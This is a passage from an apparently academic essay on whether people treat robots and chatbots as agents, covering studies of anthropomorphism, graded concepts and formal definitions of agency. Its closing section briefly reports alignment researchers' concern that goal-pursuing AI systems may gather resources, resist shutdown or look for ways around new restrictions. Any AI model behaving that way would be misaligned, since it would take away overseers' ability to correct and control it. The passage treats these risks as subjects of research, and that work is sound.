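Even when people treat machines socially, they often treat other people more socially. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they took to be human than a computer interviewer. In *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate towards robots than people usually are towards other humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots. Chatbots may be different. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the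 original theory should still apply to them because they are new and give off richer social cues than a desktop computer. The failed replication can't test this prediction because it used desktop computers.

Someone who denies that computers are like people can still think they have goals. For example, a person can sincerely deny that a chess program has a mind and also sincerely believe that it is trying to win. People also don't always play down a robot's intentions when asked, as the high ratings in Frazier and colleagues' study show.

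### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for social behaviour towards machines without assuming that people have a settled belief in the machine's mind.

| Explanation | What the person takes the machine to be at the time | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | the question doesn't come up | removing the social cues |
| Quick impression | an agent, until the person thinks about it | time to reflect |
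| Predictive strategy | something that is easier to predict as an agent | an easier way to predict it |
| Depiction | a machine that portrays a character | attending to the machinery |

Nass himself, writing with Moon, argues that people treat computers socially out of habit, applying well-learned behaviours such as politeness and returning favours, and that anthropomorphism can't explain the results. On this view, the student at the computer is acting automatically, like a shopper who says sorry after bumping into a mannequin.

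Some of the evidence fits this well. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes an experiment in which a computer taught people facts in a male or female voice. People who heard the male voice later said that the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse. It seems unlikely that they thought the computer had a gender, and a stereotype triggered by the voice would be enough to explain their answers.

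Reeves and Nass went further and traced the habit to evolution. They argued that human brains developed when only living things behaved socially, so everyone responds to social cues from a machine, whatever their age or experience. The failed replication and the difference between generations are evidence against this claim. They are weaker evidence against a learned habit, because people can unlearn one. But if the habit may fade for some machines and survive for others, defenders of this explanation need to predict which, or it will fit any result.

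### First impressions and second thoughts

Takayama's distinction between in-the-moment and reflective agency suggests another explanation. On this account, people see the machine as an agent while they are dealing with it, but reject that impression when they reflect on it. The reverse can also happen. For example, a diner may not see a discreet waiter as an agent until they think about him.

She describes how adults reacted to a beeping object like the ones in Susan Johnson's infant experiments. The adults denied that it was a true agent but still looked where it "looked", as the explanation predicts. However, following a gaze is also a strong habit, so their reaction doesn't show that they had an impression of an agent and then overruled it.

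A better test is to make reflection difficult. If people normally correct their first impression of a machine by reflecting, they should have less chance to do so when their minds are busy with something else. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) cites research suggesting that people are more inclined to see mental capacities in machines under those conditions.

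Brain imaging offers some evidence against the idea that people first attribute a mind to a robot and then reconsider. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a study in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program. Brain areas involved in thinking about other minds responded only to the human partner. However, brain scans of this kind are slow and could miss a very brief response. People can also see a robot as pursuing a goal without thinking about its mind.

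Researchers have compared what people say about robots with less direct measures, such as how they predict a robot's behaviour. Banks and Li report that these indirect measures mostly don't match people's explicit answers, except about feelings. They also cite evidence that people who treat machines socially tend to humanize them automatically but not explicitly. Thellman and colleagues' kitchen study hints at some conflict within the explicit answers too. Participants rated the robot's behaviour much like the human's but were less confident in those ratings, as Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*

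A mismatch can arise even if people make only one judgement, because two unreliable measures of the same judgement will agree poorly, and many indirect measures are noisy. Some indirect measures do match, however. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* finds that how much people's pupils widen, a sign of mental effort, predicts how sensitive they are to humanlike hints in a robot's behaviour.

### What is the robot doing?

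People might also describe a machine as an agent just because it helps them predict what the machine will do, as Dennett's chess player does. This could plausibly explain the words people choose to describe what a robot is doing, but it can't explain politeness, since complimenting a computer on its teaching doesn't help anyone predict it.

Marchesi and colleagues tested this choice of words with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenarios, each a sequence of three photographs. For each scenario, participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, either a mechanical one, such as a need for calibration, or a mental one, such as curiosity. The slider ran from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental) and started at 50.

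The average score was 40.73, so people leaned towards mechanical explanations. Of the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. The researchers emphasise that the overall average was significantly higher than 0. But nobody could score below 0, so even a modest number of mental explanations would produce that result.

The differences between scenarios are more informative. The robot was the same throughout, but the average score for a scenario ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. This fits the idea that people use whichever kind of explanation suits the case. Marchesi and colleagues compare this to how people treat a phone. People take a beep as a sign of a new message, but when the voice assistant gives a wrong answer, they may ask it why it is so stupid.

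The published averages also suggest that having other people present matters. The 13 scenarios that included at least one person averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the other 21, and eight of the nine scenarios that averaged above 50 included a person. The researchers report no difference between social and solitary scenarios, but they tested whether answers to the social scenarios rose and fell together, not whether the averages differed. The sentences also changed from one scenario to the next, so the presence of a person may not explain the difference.

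Answers tended to cluster near the ends of the slider. One scenario averaged 50.28 with a standard deviation of 41.71, so many people must have firmly chosen one explanation and many others the opposite one, rather than being indifferent. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) later developed a version of the test and found that it had a reliable structure, as reported in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*.

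Whether or not the test is reliable, it is a limited measure of belief. A participant who moves the slider towards "curiosity" is saying that the word describes the photographs better than "calibration" does, and she might say the same about a comic-strip character she knows is fictional. The researchers also had no good human comparison, because participants found the mechanical explanations strange when the pictures showed a person.

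### Robots as puppets

Clark and Fischer's own proposal is close to the comic strip comparison. They argue that people treat a social robot (one built to interact with people) as a *depiction* of an agent, just as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

People watching a frog puppet can attend to its cloth and stuffing, to the cloth as a portrayal of a frog, and to the talking frog they imagine. Clark and Fischer think that people likewise perceive a robot's machinery, see some of it as portraying a character, and pretend to interact with that character. They can do this without believing that the machine is the character.

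Their main example is a drinks robot called Smooth, which approached three Danish adults whom they call Arne, Beth and Carl. Beth took a glass of water from it. When Smooth played the word "Cheers!", she replied "Cheers" and raised her glass, although the robot had no arms to raise one in return. Then she turned to the others and spoke in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Meanwhile, Arne had looked behind the robot to see what it was carrying, and Carl had stood back and watched it out of the corner of his eye.

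The depiction account explains all of this. Beth ignored the missing arms as an audience ignores a puppeteer's hand, and she could stop being polite as soon as she turned her attention from the character to the machine. Arne and Carl chose not to engage with the character. A simple habit should have affected all three, and it is unclear why Beth's would have stopped halfway through.

But Takayama's distinction could also explain Beth's behaviour. She might have responded to Smooth as an agent when it "spoke" to her, then remembered that it was a machine. Clark and Fischer rely largely on what people say and do, and the same words and actions can come from pretending or from a passing impression.

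The proposal is controversial. Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* reports that dozens of researchers responded to it in the same journal. Some argued that people don't need a special way of thinking about depictions, because they respond similarly to things that depict nothing. For example, some owners worry about their robot vacuums, which don't portray anyone. Others argued that people think of robots as their own category rather than as portrayals of humans or animals.

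Another objection is that a robot's actions can be real. A puppet waiter brings pretend water, but Beth drank what the robot Smooth delivered. Clark and Fischer can reply that people hold the robot's designers, makers and owners responsible for what it does, much as a theatre is responsible for a prop that falls on someone. This accounts for responsibility but works less well for goals, since a robot that finds its way around the furniture to a guest is doing what Gergely and Csibra's infants expected of an agent, and people can see where it is heading without imagining a character.

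Chatbots with names and personalities seem more like puppets. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk to a chatbot called "Day" for a month without telling them that it had instructions to steer the conversation in particular ways. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". When the researchers revealed the instructions, some participants felt empowered, but others were disappointed to see what the researchers call the "puppet-string". If they had thought of Day as a puppet all along, the instructions should not have surprised them. But their disappointment may not mean that they had believed Day was an agent, because people who enjoy a play know that the actors have a script and may still not want to read it during the performance.

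### Who anthropomorphizes, and when?

None of these accounts explains much about why Beth joined in and Carl didn't. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that isn't human.

One factor in whether people see something as humanlike is *knowledge*. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when something has humanlike features or they have no better way to understand it. Another is the *wish to understand and predict* things, which is stronger in people who need to feel in control. The last is the *wish for company*, which should make lonely people more inclined to see a machine as a companion.

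Theriault and Young describe an experiment in which people saw more mind in robots after earning bonuses for predicting them, which supports the second cause. The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, while Banks and Li found that loneliness had little effect on the link between people's beliefs about an AI companion's mind and their views of its company.

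If people rely on their knowledge of humans because they lack better knowledge of machines, they should do so less once they know how a machine works. Marchesi and colleagues' results lean slightly that way. People familiar with robots averaged 36.69, compared with 41.50 for those who weren't, but the difference was not significant and the first group had only 17 people. Contrary to the prediction, regular chatbot users tend to see more mind in chatbots. They may know more about using a chatbot without knowing more about how it works, or their wish for company may outweigh what they know.

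### Fifteen minutes with Jackie

Banks and Li tried to change people's beliefs directly. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and had each talk for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a character on the companion app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie "computes" its answers and simulates social functions with no mind or emotion behind them. The other half read that Jackie "thinks" and has a warm personality based on a deep mind and emotion.

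The description had some effect on how good a companion Jackie seemed, which it should not have if people follow social habits whatever they think of the machine. Those who had read about a mind rated Jackie higher on what Banks and Li call connective coordination, a feeling of being in step with a companion who is present and caring (p = 0.04). The description made no significant difference to whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them (p = 0.57). Both groups were mostly sceptical that Jackie would make much of a companion.

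The description may not have changed people's beliefs much. At the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read about a mind agreed that Jackie was a "warm, empathetic entity", compared with 6 of the 23 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Ratings of Jackie's agency and experience moved in the expected direction, but not significantly. Some participants spent part of the conversation asking Jackie whether it had a mind or was alive, which suggests that they had not simply accepted what they read.

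People's existing beliefs may be more revealing. Those who already thought AI could feel things tended to see more potential for connection with Jackie, while those who thought AI could plan and remember tended to see it as more able to inspire them. This suggests that belief matters to companionship, and that beliefs about agency and beliefs about experience matter in different ways. But people who are enthusiastic about AI might rate both its mind and its company highly without one causing the other.

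Another problem is that the description of Jackie as having a mind also included a promise of "meaningful social connections", and Jackie then scored higher only on connection. Participants may have responded more to the promise of warmth than to the claim about a mind. A clearer test would describe Jackie to both groups as equally warm and vary only the claim about a mind.

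## Is the everyday concept of an agent itself graded?

Some people who talked to Jackie may have had no settled belief about whether it was an agent because the everyday concept doesn't determine an answer. If "agent" works like "tall", someone could know everything about a chatbot and still find no right answer. But there is a right answer if "agent" works like "odd number", and people who hesitate are just unsure what it is. Middling ratings of machines are consistent with both possibilities. Psychologists had already run into this problem with much more ordinary concepts.

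### Good and bad examples of an odd number

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example each item was of its category. English speakers usually rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. As Hampton recounts, people also process typical items faster, learn them sooner and remember them better. Many psychologists took graded responses as a sign that a category has no strict definition. On this view, its members have overlapping features, as relatives do, but no single feature that all of them must share.

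In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) applied Rosch's methods to four everyday categories (fruit, vegetable, sport and vehicle) and four that seem well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). People rated some members as better examples than others in all eight. In both kinds of category, they were also quicker to confirm that an item belonged if it was a good example.

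A third experiment tested whether the earlier participants might have had a loose notion of oddness in mind. New participants first judged whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said that being an odd number was not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

Any whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 is odd, and none is odder than another. The ratings must therefore reflect something else, perhaps how familiar a number is or how easily it comes to mind. So graded ratings of fruits are no evidence against a hidden definition of "fruit", though the experiments don't show that there is one. Graded ratings of agents would likewise be no evidence against a hidden definition of "agent".

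### How similarity could produce membership

Membership might still be graded. In Hampton's *threshold model*, typicality and membership both depend on an item's similarity to the prototype. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0 until the item is similar enough to be a borderline case, rises to 1 across the borderline region, and stays there.

His example is the notes on a piano. Everyone agrees that the notes at the top of the keyboard are high, although some are higher than others. People may disagree about notes in the middle. Whether people call a note high and how high they judge it to be both depend on its pitch.

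One version of the model gives membership, M, an exact formula. If S is an item's similarity to the prototype, and the borderline region runs from L to H, then:

M = 2 × ((S − L) / (H − L))² in the lower half of the region

M = 1 − 2 × ((H − S) / (H − L))² in the upper half

The table applies this to agents, using invented similarities on a scale from 0 to 10 and a borderline region from 2 to 6.

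| | Similarity to a typical agent | Degree of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 10 | 1 |
| Dog | 8 | 1 |
| Robot vacuum that plans its route | 5 | 0.875 |
| Robot vacuum that wanders | 4 | 0.5 |
| Thermostat | 3 | 0.125 |
| Stone | 1 | 0 |

The dog is a less typical agent than the human, but it is just as fully an agent. Only the vacuums and the thermostat are partly agents.

Hampton tested the model on judgements that McCloskey and Glucksberg had collected for 482 items in 17 categories, and measured an item's membership in a category by the proportion of people who put it there. This proportion rose with typicality, roughly following the S-shaped curve that the model predicts.

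But the proportion of people who put something in a category is not obviously its degree of membership in that category. Suppose that 60% of people say chess is a sport. They might all have firm opinions, or each person might be wavering, with a 60% chance of saying yes on any given day. Either way, two people chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Asking the same people again on another day would distinguish the two cases, because nobody would change their answer if opinions were firm, while 48% would if everyone were wavering.

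McCloskey and Glucksberg's students reversed their own verdicts less often than they disagreed with one another, so part of the disagreement came from stable differences between people and part from people who had no stable answer. This result fits graded membership better than the odd-number ratings do, because the students gave yes-or-no verdicts and already knew what chess or a carpet was. Doubts about where a sharp boundary lies could still explain it, though.

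The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith asked what it could mean for something to belong to a category to degree 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton replies that someone who lived before thermometers could have asked the same about temperature. That is a fair reply as long as different measures broadly agree. Measures of agency often don't. For example, Ladak's participants rated Cicero highest of the AI systems for agency but near the bottom for moral responsibility.

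Graded membership also causes trouble in logic. In *fuzzy logic*, a system for reasoning with partial truth, a statement that joins two claims with "and" is only as true as the less true of the two. If the wandering vacuum is an agent to degree 0.5, then "it is an agent and it is not an agent" is half true, when it should be completely false.

Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee avoid this by considering every acceptable way of drawing a sharp boundary. The contradiction is false wherever the boundary is drawn, and the vacuum's degree of membership is the share of boundaries that include it. This works for "tall", because any boundary that includes one man must include everyone taller. Hampton objects that most concepts have no measure like height, so the ordering has to come from similarity after all. "Agent" has no such measure either. A chess program plans further ahead than a dog but can't leave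 the game, and the meaning of the word doesn't settle which of the two is more of an agent.

### Agents in sentences

Much of the direct research on agents as a category comes from linguistics, where the word has a narrower meaning. In "the girl pushed the boy", linguists call the girl the Agent because she does the pushing, and the boy the Patient because he is pushed. Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Thematic roles*, describe an experiment in which adults saw scenes like this for 37 milliseconds and could still tell, more often than chance, who was acting on whom.

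But the boy is also an agent in the sense that matters for goal attribution, since he has goals and may push back in the next scene. An agent in this wider sense remains one between events, even when asleep, whereas a grammatical Agent is a participant in one event. Rissman and Majid note only a "loose connection" between the everyday word and the linguistic category.

The linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 that the grammatical role has no strict definition. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty’s ‘Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection’*, explains that he replaced the definition with a list of properties that a verb can imply about a participant:

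- it takes part by choice
- it is sentient or perceives something
- it causes an event or a change in something else
- it moves relative to something else
- it exists independently of the event (Dowty was unsure about including this).

The subject of "assassinate" has every property on the list and is an uncontroversial Agent. The subject of "see" must be sentient but need not choose or cause anything, so it is a poorer example, and linguists often give it a different label. Under Dowty's rule, the participant with the most of these properties becomes the subject of the sentence. So "Kim hugged Sandy" implies only that Kim chose to hug, whereas "Kim and Sandy hugged", which makes both people the subject, implies that both did.

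This concept seems to be graded, and Dowty thought that some of the properties are too. He mentioned computers and intelligent animals as cases where sentience might be a matter of degree. But the properties overlap, since only something sentient can choose to take part. Levin reports that Anthony Davis and Jean-Pierre Koenig suggested that several of them might reduce to a single idea, roughly that the participant controls how the situation unfolds. If so, the listed properties may be signs of one underlying property.

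*Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006) reports five experiments that tested whether ordinary speakers connect these properties with grammar. People rated the subjects of sentences as more Agent-like than the objects, even when the words were made up, as in "The rom mecked the zarg". Their ratings of subjects and objects did not differ on properties irrelevant to grammar, such as being liquid, so they weren't just rating subjects higher on everything.

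Grammar can therefore make an unknown thing seem more like an Agent. If a survey introduces a program with "it negotiates, cooperates and deceives", people might rate the program higher partly because of the sentence structure, though these experiments didn't test that.

Instruments can apparently become a little more Agent-like when they are the subject of a sentence. "The knife cut the bread" puts the knife in the position that Anna has in "Anna cut the bread with the knife". In *What Makes an Agent an Agent?*, Suozzi, Lebani and Maggiolini (2025) had 93 people rate how far instruments, Agents and Patients had five of Dowty's properties, using 39 pairs of Italian sentences that differed in this way. Some ratings depended on whether the instrument was the subject, while others depended on the meanings of the words and on general knowledge.

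Rissman and Majid pointed out in 2019 that researchers had mostly not run the classic prototype experiments on roles such as Agent. Later experiments have partly filled this gap by having people learn the category from pictures. In one, 202 English-speaking adults saw cartoons of one figure acting on another, with a red dot on one of the two figures. Each picture's category depended on whether the dotted figure was acting or being acted on, and participants had to work out this rule. After 24 pictures with feedback, only 59% could explain it.

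The people who had learned the rule then sorted new pictures. They were faster, more accurate and more confident when taking part seemed to be much more the acting figure's choice than the other figure's. Whether the acting figure moved more made no detectable difference. This is a typicality effect much like the one for birds, and choice is an important part of it. But people also responded faster to good examples of odd numbers, even though a number is either odd or not, so the effect doesn't show that being an Agent is a matter of degree. The task also always involved comparing two figures, so it can't show what people would say about one figure by itself.

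### The question that the surveys leave out

None of these studies asked people how good an example of an agent a dog, a thermostat or a chatbot is, or had them sort such things into agents and non-agents. Takayama's account of adults who denied that a beeping object was a true agent comes closest, but a judgment about one object can't show where the boundary lies or how blurred it is. The claim that some things are more typical agents than others is plausible, but it rests on indirect evidence from grammar, pictures and ratings of separate capacities.

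Even very large surveys of capacities don't show whether the everyday concept of an agent is graded. Ash, Stammbach and Tobia (2023), in *What is (and was) a person?*, collected 3,181 responses about 255 things, from frogs to robots. Each participant rated 100 of them from 1 to 10 on one property, such as planning, choosing or hunger. The ratings give every item a graded agency score, but someone who gives a frog 3 out of 10 for planning hasn't said whether a frog is an agent.

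Ash and colleagues also calculated agency scores for words based on which other words appear near them in written English. These scores correlated at 0.4 with the survey scores. "Office" tended to score high on agency and low on experience, perhaps because people write that an office decided or planned something. The researchers warn that individual rankings at the extremes are unreliable. Even so, the example shows that a method can easily produce a precise agency score for something that hardly anyone would count as an agent.

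Asking people directly whether something is an agent is difficult partly because the word is ambiguous. Ash and colleagues note that "agent" can also mean a chemical, and many English speakers will think first of spies or real estate agents. A researcher could instead ask whether a thing "tries to achieve things" or "makes its own decisions". But people might say that a thermostat does the first and not the second, so the answer depends partly on the wording.

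### Plants, the sun and the robot

The answer may also depend on who is asked. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García G., 2017) compared US college students with adults from the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama. The Ngöbe participants lived in a forested island community of about 600 people who farm, fish and dive. The researchers adapted the 2007 survey and added plants and natural things such as the sun, both of which earlier surveys had rarely included.

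In the larger of the two experiments, 24 Ngöbe adults and 35 US students ranked photographed items on each of six capacities: memory, communication, morality, hunger, pain and fear. They could leave out anything they thought lacked the capacity altogether. The table shows how often participants included each kind of thing, averaged across the capacities.

| | Ngöbe adults | US students |
|---|---|---|
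| Humans | 95% | 99% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 70% | 39% |
| Sun, ocean and rocks | 31% | 4% |
| Robot and computer | 15% | 24% |
| Tote bag | 7% | 0% |

The differences for plants and natural things were large and statistically clear, but the difference for machines was borderline (p = 0.05), so the Ngöbe participants were not simply more generous in all their judgments. The Ngöbe participants also usually described the sun, ocean and rocks as alive (75%, compared with 11% for the US students).

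These figures combine capacities for feeling with capacities for thinking, so they aren't ratings of agency in the usual sense. The 31% for the sun, ocean and rocks could also be an average of people who granted them most of the capacities and people who granted them none.

Many researchers have explained beliefs like these as *animism*, in which people extend a universal idea of the mind to things without minds. ojalehto and colleagues argue that the Ngöbe participants were using a different theory, in which agency is a capacity to interact with other things. In their smaller first experiment, with 11 people in each group, Ngöbe participants explained their rankings more often by referring to relationships and directed behaviour, and US participants by referring to consciousness and comparisons with humans. Many Ngöbe participants thought a dog's bark was enough to show that it communicates,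 while US students often wanted to know whether the dog meant to send a message.

The US students also placed animals on scales more often, for example by calling some smarter or more complex than others. They made such remarks about 6.2 times per 100 words of explanation, compared with 2.7 times in the Ngöbe explanations. The idea of a single ladder of agency with humans at the top may therefore be partly specific to one culture. Psychologists who ask people for ratings from 0 to 100 could be building that idea into their results.

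To test their account, the researchers changed the wording for some participants, asking, for example, whether a thing could feel hunger "for food or nutrients" instead of just hunger. This raised the Ngöbe participants' overall rate of inclusion from 46% to 60% but made no reliable difference to the US students. The increase was significant for the tote bag but not for plants. If interaction with the environment mattered, the new wording should probably have helped plants more than bags, so it may just have made it easier to say yes.

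The two groups differed in age, schooling and work as well as culture, but the results still make it risky to use surveys of Americans to describe "the" everyday concept of an agent. The results are compatible with the finding that Shuar and German adults read the same intentions from moving shapes, because people everywhere might recognise a chase in much the same way and still disagree about whether the sun can think.

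### One principle, a theory or several concepts?

Armstrong and colleagues outlined a *dual theory* to explain their results. In this theory, a concept has a core, which determines what belongs to it, and a set of signs that people use to identify members quickly. The core of "grandmother" is being a woman with a grandchild, and grey hair is a good sign that someone is one.

For "agent", the core might be the pursuit of goals, and the signs might include faces and self-started movement. This fits the finding that infants attributed a goal to a circle that something else had launched. It could also explain part of the cultural difference. One Ngöbe participant said that the sun "has the thought to light the world", which suggests that the participant saw the sun as pursuing a goal. Someone from Chicago might have the same concept of an agent but not believe that the sun has goals.

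However, nobody has found a core for "agent" as exact as the one for "odd number", which is a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. The efficiency principle is the best candidate, but efficiency is a matter of degree in models of inverse planning. Armstrong and colleagues also had doubts about their proposal, and went on to argue that lists of features are too limited to describe people's concepts in general.

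Another possibility is that "agent" belongs to an *intuitive theory*, an everyday explanation of why things behave as they do. People might then judge a machine by what they think is going on inside it, regardless of how it looks. Hampton acknowledges that beliefs about hidden essences can make category judgements depart from typicality, but he leaves those cases out of his model. The US students' questions about what a dog means by barking fit the intuitive-theory account well. The results of the video that explained language models as word predictors fit it less well, because learning how the models work inside hardly changed what viewers thought they could do.

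A third account is that people have several concepts and use one word, or one rating scale, for all of them. "Agent" can mean something that pursues goals, something that plans and controls itself, or something that is responsible for what it does. An owner who says that her vacuum is trying to leave the corner but isn't really an agent would not be contradicting herself, because she would be using two concepts. This account explains why different measures rank the same machines so differently, which is hard to explain if they all measure one graded property. It is probably the best-supported account of how people talk about agents, but it leaves open whether any one of those concepts, such as pursuing a goal, has a vague boundary.

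Retesting people could help separate these possibilities. Suppose a researcher asks the same people twice, a month apart, whether a robot vacuum is an agent, and many change their minds. If they were unsure about the facts, fewer should change their answers once they know exactly how the vacuum works. If they were switching between concepts, specifying one in the question should reduce the reversals, for example by asking whether the vacuum is trying to reach its charging dock. If people who know how it works still change their answers to that narrower question, as people do when asked whether a carpet is furniture, that would be the best evidence yet that the concept itself is graded.

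## What does a graded everyday concept imply for formal definitions of agency?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and many of the failures they worry about involve systems that pursue goals. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that a goal-pursuing system may behave harmfully in situations its designers did not foresee. It may also gather resources or protect itself from shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map marks a busy road as the delivery address. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure whether an AI system has either.

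If the everyday concept of an agent has no sharp boundary, that kind of precision may seem out of reach.

### The pessimistic argument

The case against exact definitions goes like this:

1. The everyday concept of an agent has typicality structure, so some things are better examples of it than others.
2. Concepts with typicality structure have no necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning conditions that every member meets and nothing else does.
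3. A formal definition of agency must capture the everyday concept.
4. So no exact definition of agency will succeed.

The philosopher William Ramsey made a similar argument in 1992 about everyday concepts in general. He argued that if people sort things by how closely they resemble a prototype, philosophers are unlikely to find short definitions without counterexamples.

The first premise is probably true of agents, although the evidence is indirect. The second is weaker. Hampton's work supports it for concepts like furniture, where typicality and membership both seem to come from similarity to a prototype. But Armstrong and colleagues found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though an exact rule decides which numbers are odd. A pessimist could avoid this counterexample by replacing "typicality structure" with "graded membership" throughout. The first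 premise would then be that some things are agents only to a degree, and nobody has good evidence for that yet.

People can also recognise something by rough signs even when it has an exact definition. They recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists found that it was H₂O, and no list of looks and tastes would have defined it. Agents might likewise share an exact property that people track only roughly. But nobody has found one, and a spider, a company and a chess program may not have any such property in common.

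If the everyday concept of agency has graded membership, that would rule out only a yes-or-no definition. A definition can be exact and still allow degrees, as Hampton's formula for membership does. Levine assumes that agency comes in degrees and doesn't treat this as an obstacle to defining it mathematically. The more serious difficulty is that a single formula can't reproduce conflicting rankings, and people rank things differently depending on what they are asked, as they did when they rated Cicero's agency and its moral responsibility.

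### Does a definition have to match the everyday concept?

Philosophers who reject a definition because of one intuitive counterexample rely on something like the third premise. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, accept a milder version. They want a *threshold* definition, which separates agents from everything else, and it must include humans and most higher animals, which they take as clear cases. In their view, things can be "up to" an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover is not an agent in this sense, because people decide whether and how it explores. They also conclude that the language models of the time were not agents.

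Symons and Abumusab argue that it is more useful to study agency in dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that the difference between machines and agents matters because people rely on machines but trust agents, and give agents responsibilities they would not give a machine. That is a good reason to want a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't show that there is a natural boundary to find, since people can set a limit on something that comes in degrees, as the law does with drunk driving.

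The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected the third premise for scientific definitions. In 1950 he described *explication*, which means replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one fit for a stated purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, but it can differ considerably if it is exact and fruitful, meaning it lets people state many general truths. It should also be as simple as those aims allow.

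His example was "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. They found this grouping more useful because they could say much more that was true of every fish, not because they had discovered that the old word excluded whales.

By this standard, a definition of agency could classify thermostats differently than most people do and still be good, as long as it helped with its purpose, for example by predicting which AI systems will look for a way around a new restriction.

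P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept can change the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but worse than a specialised tool for some of them. His reply works when an engineer wants to predict what a system will do. It works less well when someone asks whether a chatbot really wants anything, because a more exact prediction may not answer that question. A technical definition can even mislead people. If a company says its product is "not an agent" in a technical sense, customers may conclude that it doesn't pursue goals.

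### Agents and devices

One way to make the concept exact is to ask whether a goal explains something's behaviour better than a rule for reacting does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this question, which they take from Dennett, into a calculation. A *device* responds directly to its inputs, for example by turning whenever it meets a wall. An *agent* usually takes the best action for some goal, but can make mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds:

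P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules. The calculation works like the earlier one for the disc moving between A and B, except that it compares having a goal with following a rule, not just with moving at random.

They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device's action depended on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved, so there were about 280 trillion possible sets of rules. The odds in the table come from the published likelihoods.

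| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | device | over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon instead of 36 | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random | device | about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path has much better odds of coming from an agent than the direct one because its balloon was hard to reach, which made the path longer and gave the observer more evidence. These odds measure confidence, one of the four things "degree of agency" can mean, so they don't show that the clumsy triangle is more of an agent. The calculation classifies the random triangle as a device only because it has no third option, and neither explanation predicts that triangle's path well.

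The judgment also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked overwhelmingly like an agent if the observer assumed that agents could change goals, but a device explained its movement better if the observer assumed that agents kept the same goal throughout.

Some familiar cases are classified much as Dennett suggested. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but physics does. A thermostat is borderline because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacted to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to describe the network as a device.

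Everyday judgement may differ most from Orseau and colleagues' calculation in the case of the wall-following triangle. They admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. A simple robot vacuum behaves similarly, and its owner may well say it is trying to get out of a corner. Orseau and colleagues left open how well their calculation matches human judgements, which would be easy to test by showing people the same paths.

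### Would it adapt?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who only watched could mistake this luck for purpose, because the rock stops the water as well as anything designed to. But the rock is not an agent under their definition, because it would not do anything differently if the pipe were wider.

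In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. A mouse that goes left gets it only 30% of the time. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If it starts going left, it passes the test. If it keeps going right, its earlier success didn't come from pursuing the cheese.

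The barrier experiment with infants has almost the same structure as the definition. In effect, the infants expected the small circle to adapt once the rectangle was gone. The definition uses that expectation as its test of agency, whereas the infants only had to watch and be surprised.

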